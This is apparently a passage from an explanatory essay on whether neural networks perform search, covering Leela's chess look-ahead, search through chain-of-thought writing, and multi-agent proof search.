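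The preference for safety may help in most games, though it can be wrong in the rare position where a sacrifice wins. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the last layer raised the rating by about 600 points. The final choice seems to combine look-ahead with learned preferences, and either can prevail. So even for one network and one move, there may be no single answer to whether the network is a collection of heuristics or a searcher.

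Chess is also unusually favourable to look-ahead. Its rules are exact, future positions are easy to define, and Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a search program. The network shows that look-ahead can develop within a forward pass, but we can infer little from it about how common such mechanisms are in networks that learn to predict text.

### Search outside the forward pass

A system can search even if its network doesn't. Leela's search program explores continuations, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Language models can do something similar with a chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer and every later forward pass can use what it has already written.

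Suppose a model has to find a factor of 8,051. It writes that the number's square root is a little under 90, tries 79, finds a remainder of 72, tries 83, and finds that 83 × 97 is exactly 8,051. The written process generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one, so it is a search. But a rule for suggesting the next number, some arithmetic and a rule for when to stop would have been enough to produce it, without any single forward pass having to compare two candidates.

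Writing also lets a model take more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows. A model with 80 layers can carry out at most 80 layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token, but over 10,000 tokens it can carry out up to 800,000, using the text as memory. The argument that search within a pass takes too much computation therefore doesn't apply to search in writing. Sandmann and colleagues, following François Chollet, describe reasoning models as policies that guide a search through possible chains of thought.

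The two levels can affect each other during training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of reasoning that worked, so the results of search in writing gradually change what the model computes in a single pass. Leela's network similarly learned from the results of search and developed some look-ahead of its own. It is not yet known whether language models also develop look-ahead this way, since training could equally teach them better rules for choosing the next step.

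Search can also be spread across many copies of a model. For example, thousands of copies could work on an open problem in mathematics, trying different approaches and building on the promising ones until one writes a proof that passes a computer check.

Such a system can succeed with very different networks inside it. Each forward pass might apply heuristics that make a promising next step slightly more likely, while the search happens through the agents' written work and proof checking. Or each pass might itself compare several approaches before producing a token. The finished proof would look the same in both cases, because whether something searches depends on its internal workings and good results alone cannot establish it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

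If the bag-of-heuristics view were right about forward passes, individual heuristics might fail in unfamiliar conditions. But a system that uses them to propose steps, checks the results and tries again can recover from many of those failures. It could pursue a goal by means that never appeared in its training, even if no single forward pass contained a search.
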